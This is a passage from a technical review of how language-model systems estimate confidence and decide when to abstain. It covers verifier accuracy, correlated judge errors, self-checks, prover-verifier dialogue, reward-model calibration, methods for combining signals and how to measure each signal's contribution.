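- **The same model.** The system asks the model whether its own answer is true. The model may lack the same knowledge in both steps.

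Some answers are also easier to check than to find. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks. It measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers the verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. The gain was larger on mathematics, Sudoku and logic problems than on questions about facts or specialist science. A model can check a completed Sudoku using only the rules, but to check a fact it needs the same knowledge as it would to answer the question.

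### How a pass or a fail changes confidence

Let $a$ be the accuracy before the check, $s$ the share of right answers that the verifier passes, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it passes. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{as}{as + (1-a)f}, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{a(1-s)}{a(1-s) + (1-a)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It passes 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so a pass raises confidence to 54/66, or 82%. It fails 6 right answers and 28 wrong ones, so a failure lowers confidence to 6/34, or 18%. The same verdict leads to a different confidence when the questions are harder or easier:

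| Accuracy beforehand | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 56% | 6% |
| 60% | 82% | 18% |
| 90% | 96% | 56% |

The value of the verifier's verdict depends on the penalty for refusing. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a refusal, Chow's threshold is 0.80. Refusing all 100 questions gives a total penalty of 20. Answering only those that pass gives 18.8 (12 for errors and 6.8 for refusals), so the verifier reduces the total only slightly. If the refusal penalty is 0.4, answering everything and refusing everything both give 40, while following the verdict gives 25.6. If it is 0.1, the threshold is 0.90 and the system should withhold even the answers that pass.

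The developer has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from answers that both people and the verifier have judged, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes. With only 40 wrong answers, an estimate of 30% for $f$ has a standard error of about 7 points. Within one standard error of that estimate, the confidence after a pass ranges from 78% to 86%, which includes the 0.80 threshold. The rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that using one set of rates for two models can reverse which appears more accurate.

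### When the verifier makes the same mistakes

A verifier that shares the model's misconceptions passes more of its wrong answers. With accuracy still at 60% and the verifier still passing 90% of right answers, the verdict loses its value as $f$ rises:

| Wrong answers passed | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 14% |
| 30% | 82% | 18% |
| 60% | 69% | 27% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% |

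In the last row, the verifier passes right and wrong answers equally often, so its verdict provides no information. Shared mistakes can also harm calibration. If the developer measured $f$ as 30% on one model's answers but the real rate for another is 60%, the system will report 82% confidence in answers that are right 69% of the time.

Lu and colleagues found that verifiers passed more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled those of the answering model. Gains from verification were smallest when a model checked itself, slightly larger within a model family, and largest across families. Self-checks added almost nothing for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models, probably because these models already check their work as they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% and 73% of their outputs, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The difference in gains may also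 arise partly because a strong model has few errors of its own to remove, while the other models it checks are often weaker.

A second verifier helps less if its errors overlap with those of the first. If two verifiers pass shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of wrong answers, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, they both pass

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two verifiers each pass 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and their verdicts are independent, a pass from both raises confidence from 60% to 93%. If their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5 on both right and wrong answers, 19.5% of wrong answers pass both verifiers instead of 9%, and confidence rises only to 87%.

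*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to analyse 15 open models that judged the same true and false claims. The paper uses probes to read some of the verdicts from the models' internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A less accurate partner can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation.

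Gorbett and colleagues' result is much less encouraging than Lu and colleagues' result for verifiers from other families. The difference in tasks may explain this. Lu and colleagues had verifiers read complete solutions, where a familiar line of reasoning could mislead them, while Gorbett and colleagues used short claims that none of the models had written. A developer should therefore measure how often a verifier accepts wrong answers, and not assume that one from another family will do so less often.

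Gorbett and colleagues also show how to find some shared errors without labels. They give both models two claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. This test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Larger panels have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine model judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found similar clustering but noted that some items may be harder for every judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that using a different kind of automated grader did not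 remove the overlap in errors.

Better models may not solve this either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers to grade the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

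### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

The usual self-check is P(True), which Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, traces to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). The model receives the question with its proposed answer and has to reply "True" or "False". The system reads the logits of the two words, $\ell_{\text{True}}$ and $\ell_{\text{False}}$, and computes

$$c = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}}).$$

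If the logit for "True" is 1.5 higher than the logit for "False", the confidence is 0.82. The check takes one extra pass through the model, so it should be used only if it improves on the token probabilities the system already has.

Phalod tested this on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, with five open models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters. The models did not write answers. Phalod scored every option by the log-probabilities of its tokens and applied a softmax to the option scores. One baseline averages the log-probabilities over an option's tokens, and the other sums them. The self-check judges the answer chosen by the average. Each cell gives AUROC, then AURC (lower is better):

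| Benchmark and model | Average | Self-check | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Phi-2 | 0.547 / 0.427 | 0.759 / 0.275 | 0.693 / 0.233 |
| ARC, Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 / 0.472 | 0.765 / 0.298 | 0.693 / 0.273 |
| ARC, Qwen-7B | 0.555 / 0.364 | 0.886 / 0.143 | 0.753 / 0.154 |
| ARC, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 / 0.731 | 0.525 / 0.700 | 0.537 / 0.714 |
| ARC, DeepSeek-8B | 0.511 / 0.722 | 0.463 / 0.751 | 0.533 / 0.724 |
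| TruthfulQA, Phi-2 | 0.590 / 0.478 | 0.608 / 0.465 | 0.659 / 0.410 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-1.5B | 0.611 / 0.488 | 0.548 / 0.543 | 0.634 / 0.508 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen-7B | 0.593 / 0.416 | 0.667 / 0.371 | 0.742 / 0.266 |
| TruthfulQA, TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.562 / 0.691 | 0.363 / 0.807 | 0.503 / 0.782 |
| TruthfulQA, DeepSeek-8B | 0.614 / 0.514 | 0.494 / 0.605 | 0.578 / 0.581 |

The self-check did much better than the average for Phi-2 and both Qwen models on ARC. For Qwen-7B, the share of questions that the system could answer with at most 10% errors rose from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, only Qwen-7B clearly improved. TinyLlama's AUROC was 0.363, far worse than chance.

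Phalod suggests that a model may detect shaky reasoning but not a false belief, such as the common misconceptions collected in TruthfulQA. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so this explanation remains a guess. A second prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.548 to 0.620, but the other differences between prompts were 0.03 or less. The DeepSeek results are weak evidence about reasoning models, because Phalod scored the options without letting the model reason first. The model got only 27.8% of ARC questions right, close to chance with four options.

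### Why the choice of baseline changes the verdict

The self-check looks much less useful when compared with the sum. On TruthfulQA, the sum had a better AUROC and AURC than the self-check for all five models. On ARC, the self-check had a better AUROC for Phi-2 and both Qwen models, but of these three, it had a better AURC only for Qwen-7B.

One reason is that averaging log-probabilities over tokens weakens the baseline. Suppose two options have four tokens each and their log-probabilities sum to −4 and −8. The softmax of the sums gives the first option a probability of 0.98, but the softmax of the averages, −1 and −2, gives it only 0.73. Averaging here is equivalent to using a temperature of 4, the number of tokens. Since options vary in length from question to question, averaging effectively applies a different temperature to each question, which can disturb the ranking of questions by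 confidence.

The sum can also choose a different answer. Under the sum, 23.5% of the most confident 80% of Qwen-7B's answers on ARC were wrong, so at least 61.2% of all its answers were right, and probably well over that. Under the average, 60.2% were right. Since AURC also depends on accuracy, a difference like this may explain why the sum has the better AURC for Phi-2 on ARC while the self-check has the better AUROC.

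For a developer choosing between complete systems, this is a fair comparison, and the sum is often the better choice because it needs no second pass. The comparison does not show whether the self-check adds information. To find out, Phalod would have to apply the self-check to the answers chosen using the sum.

The self-check's values were poor probabilities even where it ranked answers well. Qwen-7B's ECE on ARC worsened from 0.166 to 0.239 as its AUROC rose to 0.886. Its Brier score was 0.238, barely better than the 0.240 from always forecasting the model's overall accuracy. Rescaling could correct these probabilities. TinyLlama's ECE on TruthfulQA rose from 0.040 to 0.591, and rescaling could not fix its ranking of answers.

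### Making the model defend its answer

Prover-Verifier Deliberation, from Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, replaces the single true-or-false question with a dialogue:

1. One model, the prover, chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that a reader could check separately.
2. Another model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim.
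3. After a challenge, the prover defends that claim and may change its answer.
4. The dialogue ends with acceptance, rejection or the verifier's twelfth turn, which counts as a rejection.

The system treats an answer as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. Sedoc and colleagues tested this on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the verifier. They compared it with plain sampling, which answers only when eight samples all agree:

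| Method | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call playing both roles | 63% | 83.9% | 1 |
| Deliberation | 77% | 84.2% | About 3 |
| Deliberation with a stricter verifier | 65% | 89.9% | About 6 |
| Eight matching samples | 72% | 91.5% | 8 |

Deliberation uses fewer calls by this count, but sampling was more accurate. Based on the reported percentages, deliberation answered about 152 questions and got 24 wrong, while sampling answered 142 and got 12 wrong, so deliberation answered ten more questions but got two fewer right. The stricter version of deliberation had lower coverage and accuracy than sampling and saved only about two calls. Sampling with three calls would have been a fairer comparison for the standard version. An appendix gives different figures for standard deliberation, 93.5% accuracy at 54.5% coverage, so its exact trade-off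 between accuracy and coverage is uncertain.

The dialogue is more promising as an addition to sampling. When all eight samples agreed, the answer was right 91.5% of the time. This rose to 96.3% when the stricter verifier also accepted the answer and fell to 77.1% when it did not. Among the answers on which all samples agreed, the verifier accepted 79% of the right ones and 33% of the wrong ones. It therefore adds information beyond sample agreement, although this result rests on only 12 wrong answers. Requiring both signals reduced coverage to 54%.

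A weak verifier can make the decision worse. When Haiku verified Sonnet's answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the answers it accepted were right 15.2% of the time, compared with about 22% for the rest. When Gemini 3.1 Pro verified GPT-5.5's answers, the accepted answers were right 59.0% of the time, compared with 31.0% for the rest. Measuring this gap in accuracy requires knowing which answers are right, although Sedoc and colleagues describe its collapse as a warning that needs no labels.

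### Are reward models and judges calibrated?

A process reward model scores a partial solution, and many researchers interpret the score as the probability that the answering model will reach the right answer. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested this interpretation by having six models complete the same partial solutions many times and counting the successes. The reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gave scores that were usually too high. Their ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on harder AIME problems.

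The reward model's overestimates lowered accuracy when the system used its scores to decide how many solutions to generate. Llama-3.2-1B got 22.6% of MATH500 right with one attempt per question and 47.6% when the reward model chose the best of 64. With raw scores, the system generated about one solution per question and got 22.8% right. With calibrated scores, it used 64% of the full budget and got 46.2% right.

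Temperature scaling helped when the reward model overestimated every solution by a similar amount, but it was generally inadequate on AIME. Park and colleagues instead retrained the reward model's output layer on solutions to 500 questions, which lowered the AIME errors to between 0.004 and 0.098. The 0.004 error was for Llama-3.2-1B, which solved only 0.4% of those problems, so a constant forecast near zero would have done about as well.

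Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate two causes of the error. Let $r$ be the score, $q_1$ the success rate of the model that produced the training data, and $q_2$ that of the model now answering. Then

$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

The first part of the error comes from imperfect training, and the second from using the reward model with a different language model. If a strong model would finish a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and a weak one 50%, a reward model trained perfectly on the strong model's completions still overestimates the weak model by 0.30. The second part disappears once the solution is complete, because a finished answer is right or wrong whichever model wrote it. The errors that Park and colleagues measured on partial solutions may therefore overstate the problem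 for a system that scores only finished answers.

For judges that compare two answers, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, measured how well confidence in the verdict matched its accuracy. They compared the judge's stated confidence, agreement among ten verdicts, and a probe of its internal activations. The table gives the range of ECE over six judges:

| Confidence signal | PPE Correctness | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
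|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.074–0.213 | 0.107–0.263 | 0.007–0.078 |
| Agreement among verdicts | 0.109–0.261 | 0.105–0.259 | 0.031–0.249 |
| Probe | 0.018–0.075 | 0.048–0.135 | 0.067–0.190 |

The researchers trained the probe on other examples from the PPE collection, and it remained the best calibrated on JudgeBench. On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, the probe was too cautious and stated confidence had a lower ECE for every judge. (Whether a threshold on a probe can guarantee an error rate is a separate question.)

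A refusal system cannot use these values directly as the probability that an answer is right, because a judge can correctly prefer one answer over another even when both are wrong. To estimate that probability, the developer would need to have the judge score single answers and then calibrate those scores against correctness labels for the same answers.

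## How are several signals joined into one probability?

A refusal system may have a token probability, an agreement rate, a sufficiency label and a verifier's verdict for the same answer, but Chow's rule compares only one probability with a threshold. The system can get that probability in three steps:

1. It lists the signals as numbers, $s_1, \dots, s_K$, writing a yes-or-no verdict as 1 or 0.
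2. A combining model turns the list into one score.
3. If that score is not yet a probability, a final correction maps it to one.

The signals don't start on a common scale. *Confidence as Control*, a survey by Li, Zhou and colleagues of how systems use confidence, applies the word to any reliability signal that affects a decision, whether or not it is a probability. An agreement rate of 0.7 means that 70% of repeated answers agree, while 0.7 from a retriever may be a similarity between embeddings. Averaging the two gives a number with no clear meaning, so the developer needs labelled answers to learn how much each signal should count.

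### Logistic regression in log-odds form

The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so 60% corresponds to odds of 1.5. Logistic regression adds up the signals on the scale of log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_K s_K.$$

Raising $s_j$ by one unit multiplies the odds by $e^{w_j}$ if the other signals stay the same. A verifier's pass with a weight of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 4. When a signal is already a probability, its log-odds are often a better input, because going from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the odds, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 barely changes them.

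The fit chooses the weights that minimise the log loss on the calibration set, where $z_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$-\sum_i \bigl[z_i \ln p_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr].$$

Like the Brier score, log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards reporting the true probability. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$\sum_i (z_i - p_i) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_i (z_i - p_i)\,s_{ij} = 0 \text{ for every signal } j.$$

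On the calibration set, the average confidence therefore equals the accuracy. For a yes-or-no signal, this is also true within the group of answers with a yes and within the group with a no. Developers usually add a penalty on large weights, which makes these equalities slightly inexact but the fit more stable.

A signal's weight measures what it adds to the other signals in the model, so it is a poor guide to how useful the signal is on its own. Joren and colleagues' sufficiency label got a weight of zero for Gemma on MuSiQue, although Gemma was much more accurate when the context was sufficient. Weights also depend on units, so changing a score from a 0–1 scale to a 0–100 scale divides its weight by 100.

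### Why correlated evidence causes overconfidence

Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 answers right. Repeated samples agree on 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so agreement multiplies the odds by 3. A verifier passes 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, so a pass multiplies them by 4. If the two signals are independent once we know whether the answer is right, both together give

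$$1.5 \times 3 \times 4 = 18, \qquad p = \tfrac{18}{19} \approx 95\%.$$

But agreement and a verifier can share errors, just as two verifiers can. Suppose both signals are positive for 75% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones. Together they multiply the odds by only 5, from 1.5 to 7.5, which gives a probability of 88%. Multiplying by 12 counts the shared evidence twice.

The same double counting makes the system too pessimistic when both signals are negative:

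| Agreement | Verifier | Right | Wrong | True accuracy | Assuming independence | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Pass | 450 | 60 | 88% | 95% | 89% |
| Yes | Fail | 90 | 60 | 60% | 53% | 56% |
| No | Pass | 30 | 20 | 60% | 46% | 48% |
| No | Fail | 30 | 260 | 10% | 5% | 12% |

Logistic regression corrects most of the overconfidence by shrinking the weights. Going from no agreement to agreement adds 3.04 to the log-odds under independence but 2.20 in the fitted model, and the verifier's weight falls from 2.77 to 1.89. If the penalty is 0.1 for a refusal and 1 for an error, Chow's threshold is 0.90. A system that assumes independence then answers all 510 questions in the top row and makes 60 errors, for a total penalty of 60. A system that uses the fitted model refuses all 510, for a total penalty of 51.

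The regression is still wrong in the two middle rows because it gives the verifier the same weight whether or not the samples agree. Adding the product $s_1s_2$ as a third input removes the error in this example. But only 50 of the 1,000 answers pass the verifier although the samples disagree, so a calibration set of 100 would contain about five such answers, too few to estimate the extra weight well.

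### Fixed weights: BSDetector

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) presents BSDetector, an early method that combines two signals without fitting. It doesn't need token probabilities or labelled answers.

To measure agreement, it samples five more answers with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. An entailment model estimates the probability that each one does not contradict the original answer. BSDetector gives this probability a weight of 0.8 and an exact match a weight of 0.2, then averages over the five samples to get $O$. For self-reflection, it asks the model twice whether the original answer is correct, scores "correct" as 1, "not sure" as 0.5 and "incorrect" as 0, and averages the replies to get $S$. The confidence is

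$$C = 0.7\,O + 0.3\,S.$$

If $O$ is 0.78 and the model replies "correct" and then "not sure", $C$ is about 0.77. The table gives AUROC for GPT-3.5 Turbo on two sets of arithmetic problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), a commonsense quiz (CSQA) and TriviaQA:

| Dataset | Agreement alone | Self-reflection alone | BSDetector without the reasoning prompt | BSDetector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.660 | 0.831 | 0.837 | 0.951 |
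| SVAMP | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.882 | 0.927 |
| CSQA | 0.583 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.655 | 0.792 | 0.817 |

The agreement baseline lacks both the reasoning prompt and the exact-match term, so comparing it with the full method overstates the benefit of combining signals. On GSM8K, nearly all of the gain comes from the reasoning prompt, and without it the combination is hardly better than self-reflection alone. The original answer comes from a plain prompt and is right only 47% of the time, so comparing it with reasoned answers probably works partly by checking whether it is correct. On TriviaQA, most of the gain comes from combining the signals.

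Chen and Mueller report AUROC but no calibration error, so a BSDetector confidence of 0.77 doesn't mean that 77% of such answers are right.

### Multiplication: CoCoA

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, multiply two measures of uncertainty:

$$u = u_{\text{info}} \times u_{\text{cons}}, \qquad u_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-g_i).$$

Here $u_{\text{info}}$ is computed from the token probabilities, for example as the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and $g_i$ is the similarity between the answer and sample $i$, from 0 to 1. The method has no weights to fit, but it needs token probabilities.

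Suppose answer A has probability 0.5 and an average dissimilarity of 0.20 from the samples. Its uncertainty is $0.69 \times 0.20 = 0.14$. Answer B has probability 0.05 but a dissimilarity of only 0.02, so its uncertainty is $3.00 \times 0.02 = 0.06$. CoCoA gives B higher confidence, which makes sense if B is one of many ways to word the same fact. However, a mistake that the model repeats in every sample also gets an uncertainty near zero, whatever its token probabilities are.

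Vashurin and colleagues measure performance with the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. It divides the gain in answer quality over random refusal by the gain from refusing the worst answers first, so 0 is random and 1 is perfect. They consider refusal rates of up to 50%. The table gives the average PRR over four question-answering datasets:

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
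| Answer probability | 0.409 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.356 | 0.423 | 0.439 |
| Average similarity among samples | 0.406 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| CoCoA with answer probability | 0.451 | 0.509 | 0.511 |

The gains over answer probability are consistent but small (0.034 to 0.042). Adding the two parts worked less well than multiplying them, which Vashurin and colleagues attribute to an interaction between the signals. A difference in scale may also contribute. Dissimilarity never exceeds 1, while the negative log-probability can be much larger, so agreement has little effect on a plain sum. The sum would be 0.89 for A and 3.02 for B, which reverses their order. Multiplication avoids this problem because doubling the scale of one part leaves the ranking unchanged.

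CoCoA's output is not a probability. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) clips the values and rescales them over the dataset to fit between 0 and 1. This doesn't calibrate the score, because the rescaling doesn't use the correctness of the answers.

### Weighted averages tuned on graded answers

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, convert every signal to a 0–1 score and fit the weights of an average:

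$$C = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

A search program tries different weights for the signals and keeps those with the best AUROC or F1 on graded answers. (F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the system accepts.) The signals include several measures of agreement among 15 samples, token probabilities where available, and verdicts from the same model and from another model.

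An earlier version of *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* used 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks. For Gemini 1.0 Pro, the tuned average had a better F1 than the best single signal on one benchmark (0.62 against 0.58 on GSM8K), equalled it on two and was slightly worse on three. This is a demanding comparison, because a developer wouldn't know in advance which signal would be best. The lowest token probability, for instance, did well on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, but ranked near the bottom on GSM8K. The tuned average did better in a later version of the paper, which covers four models. It beat the best single signal in 18 of 24 comparisons by AUROC and 16 of 24 by F1.

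A weighted average can never exceed its highest input. In the earlier example, agreement alone implies 82% and a verifier's pass alone implies 86%, so no weighted average of the two can reach the true 88%. Tuning the weights for AUROC also doesn't optimize calibration. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026) reports that a tuned average and logistic regression both had an AUROC of 0.83 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, but the average had an ECE of 0.42 and logistic regression had an ECE of 0.08.

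### What 100 labelled answers can do

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, combined 19 signals using 100 labelled answers. They compared raw scores with two kinds of preparation. Normalisation subtracts each signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which requires no labels. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function that maps each signal to its observed accuracy. The table gives PRR:

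| Method | TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini | GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | GSM8K, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single signal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Mean of raw scores | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mean of normalised scores | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Linear model, raw scores | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Linear model, isotonic scores | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
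| Single decision tree | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

The linear model with isotonic inputs was the most reliable. It matched the best single signal in one setting and beat it in the other three, for an average gain of 0.025. The normalised mean had the largest gain in any setting, 0.06 on TriviaQA with GPT-4o mini, but it did worse than the best single signal on GSM8K, where equal weighting gave weak signals too much influence.

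Two of the 19 signals are models trained on labelled answers, so the full system used more than 100 labels. Bakman and colleagues repeated the test without those two and still improved on the best remaining signal. But PRR measures only ranking, so these results don't show that 100 labels are enough for calibrated probabilities.

### Choosing a combining model

More flexible models can represent more complicated relations between signals, but they need more labels. With ten signals, logistic regression fits 11 numbers, while a neural network with one layer of 16 units fits 193. A decision tree can learn a rule such as "trust agreement only if the verifier passes", but a single tree divides a small calibration set into groups of a few answers, which makes its probability estimates noisy. Random forests reduce this noise by averaging many trees, and boosted trees add small trees one at a time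 to correct earlier errors.

| Method | Approximate labels needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights or multiplication | None to rank answers | The weights may not suit the task |
| Tuned weighted average | 100–200 | Poor calibration |
| Logistic regression | 100–300 | Misses interactions between signals |
| Random forest or boosted trees | 300–500 or more | Overfits small sets, especially with boosting |
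| Small neural network | Usually more than trees | Overfits and gives extreme probabilities |

The three middle label counts follow the results of Chauhan and colleagues, who judged logistic regression the best overall compromise. Bouchard and Chauhan had earlier found that most single signals outperformed it, but they gave no figures, so the reason for the difference is unclear. None of these studies tested a neural network to combine the signals.

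Label counts can also mislead when errors are rare. If a model is right 95% of the time, 100 labelled answers contain only about five errors, so even logistic regression has few examples of errors to learn from. Grading extra low-confidence answers would find more errors, but the developer then has to weight the sample to match ordinary use, or the estimated probabilities of a correct answer will be too low.

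### Correcting the combined score

Platt scaling, with its fitted scale and offset, also works on a combined score $S$:

$$\hat p = \sigma(aS + b).$$

It suits small calibration sets and works on scores outside the 0–1 range. For an uncertainty score such as CoCoA's, $a$ is negative.

Isotonic regression sorts the answers by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever a higher-scoring group has lower accuracy. Suppose six answers, from lowest to highest score, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, where 1 means correct. The second answer is right but the next two are wrong, so the method merges these three and gives each a probability of 1/3. The six probabilities are then 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. With so few labels, the method assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 from only one or two answers and creates ties. Larger calibration sets reduce both problems.

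A final correction can repair double counting if the combined probabilities rank the cases correctly. In the example with agreement and a verifier, isotonic regression would map the overconfident 95% to 88%, both 53% and 46% to 60%, and 5% to 10%. If the ranking is wrong, fixing it requires different weights or another signal.

If a developer fits an unpenalised logistic regression and then fits Platt scaling to its log-odds on the same labelled answers, the second step changes nothing, because the regression's scale and offset are already the best for those answers. Fitting Platt scaling on separate answers is more useful because it can correct the regression's overconfidence on new data. But when there are few labels, splitting them leaves fewer for each fit.

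### Without token probabilities or labels

A system without token probabilities can still combine agreement, stated confidence, retrieval support and a verifier's verdict. Del and colleagues found that averaging agreement and stated confidence worked well with only two samples, and Chauhan and colleagues found that combinations of sampling signals did nearly as well as the full set.

*Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) notes that temperature scaling and isotonic regression both require labels. Without labels, a developer can still rank answers using BSDetector, CoCoA or a mean of normalised scores, and refuse a fixed share with the lowest confidence. But the developer can't learn how often the answers are right by rescaling those scores.

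Even 50 labelled answers can reveal a large calibration error. If 60% of them are correct, the standard error is about 7 points, which is small enough to show that an average score of 90% is too high. With so few labels, keeping the fixed weights and fitting only the two parameters of Platt scaling is safer than estimating a separate weight for every signal.

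## How can the contribution of one signal be measured?

Each signal in a combining model uses resources, such as the computation for repeated answers or an extra call to a verifier, so a developer needs to know whether it contributes enough to justify them. Comparing the performance of systems that use different sets of signals measures this contribution better than looking at fitted weights, which are a poor guide to it.

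*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts methods for measuring an input's contribution into three kinds. Some leave out one input at a time, some use only one input at a time, and some consider every subset of inputs. The framework covers the inputs of any predictive model, so it also applies to confidence signals.

### Three measures of the same two signals

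Suppose a model gets 60% of its questions right and the system has to answer half of them. Its selective accuracy depends on which signals it uses to choose that half:

| Signals used | Selective accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|
| None (the system refuses at random) | 0.60 |
| Answer dispersion | 0.80 |
| Verifier | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.82 |

A removal experiment, or ablation, takes one signal out of the full system and measures how much accuracy falls. Without the verifier, accuracy falls from 0.82 to 0.80, so its measured contribution is 0.02. But using the verifier alone raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.80, which puts its contribution at 0.20. The figures for dispersion are the same.

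The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages a signal's contribution over all orders in which the developer could add the signals. The verifier contributes 0.20 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.11. For $K$ signals, let $v(S)$ be the performance of a system that uses the set $S$. The value of signal $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{K-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

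| Measure | Credit for each signal | Sum | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.02 | 0.04 | What would the full system lose without this signal? |
| Use alone | 0.20 | 0.40 | What would this signal achieve with no others? |
| Shapley value | 0.11 | 0.22 | What is a fair share of the total gain? |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual gain of 0.22. But a developer considering switching off the verifier needs the 0.02, and one who can use only a single signal needs the 0.20. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that the fairness rules behind the Shapley value do not make it suitable for choosing which inputs to keep. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) conclude that no single score can show both whether an input is informative by itself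 and whether it adds anything to the others.

### Substitutes and complements

A small loss on removal can mean that a signal is useless or that another signal replaces it. In the example, the loss is 0.02 when either signal is removed but 0.22 when both are. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, simulated this with three groups of ten inputs. The second group was almost a copy of the first, and the third was nearly independent of both. Used alone, the groups reduced the squared error by 3.93, 3.93 and 0.58. Removing either of the first two from the full model changed the error by 0.01 or less, while removing the third, the weakest on its own, raised it by 1.01.

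Au and colleagues also tried adding the groups one at a time, starting with the most useful. Over 100 repetitions, this procedure began with the first group 46 times and the second 54 times, and always added the third group next. It added the remaining near-copy only 15 times. This procedure is more useful than any of the three measures for a developer with a limited budget, because it shows what each further signal would add to those already chosen.

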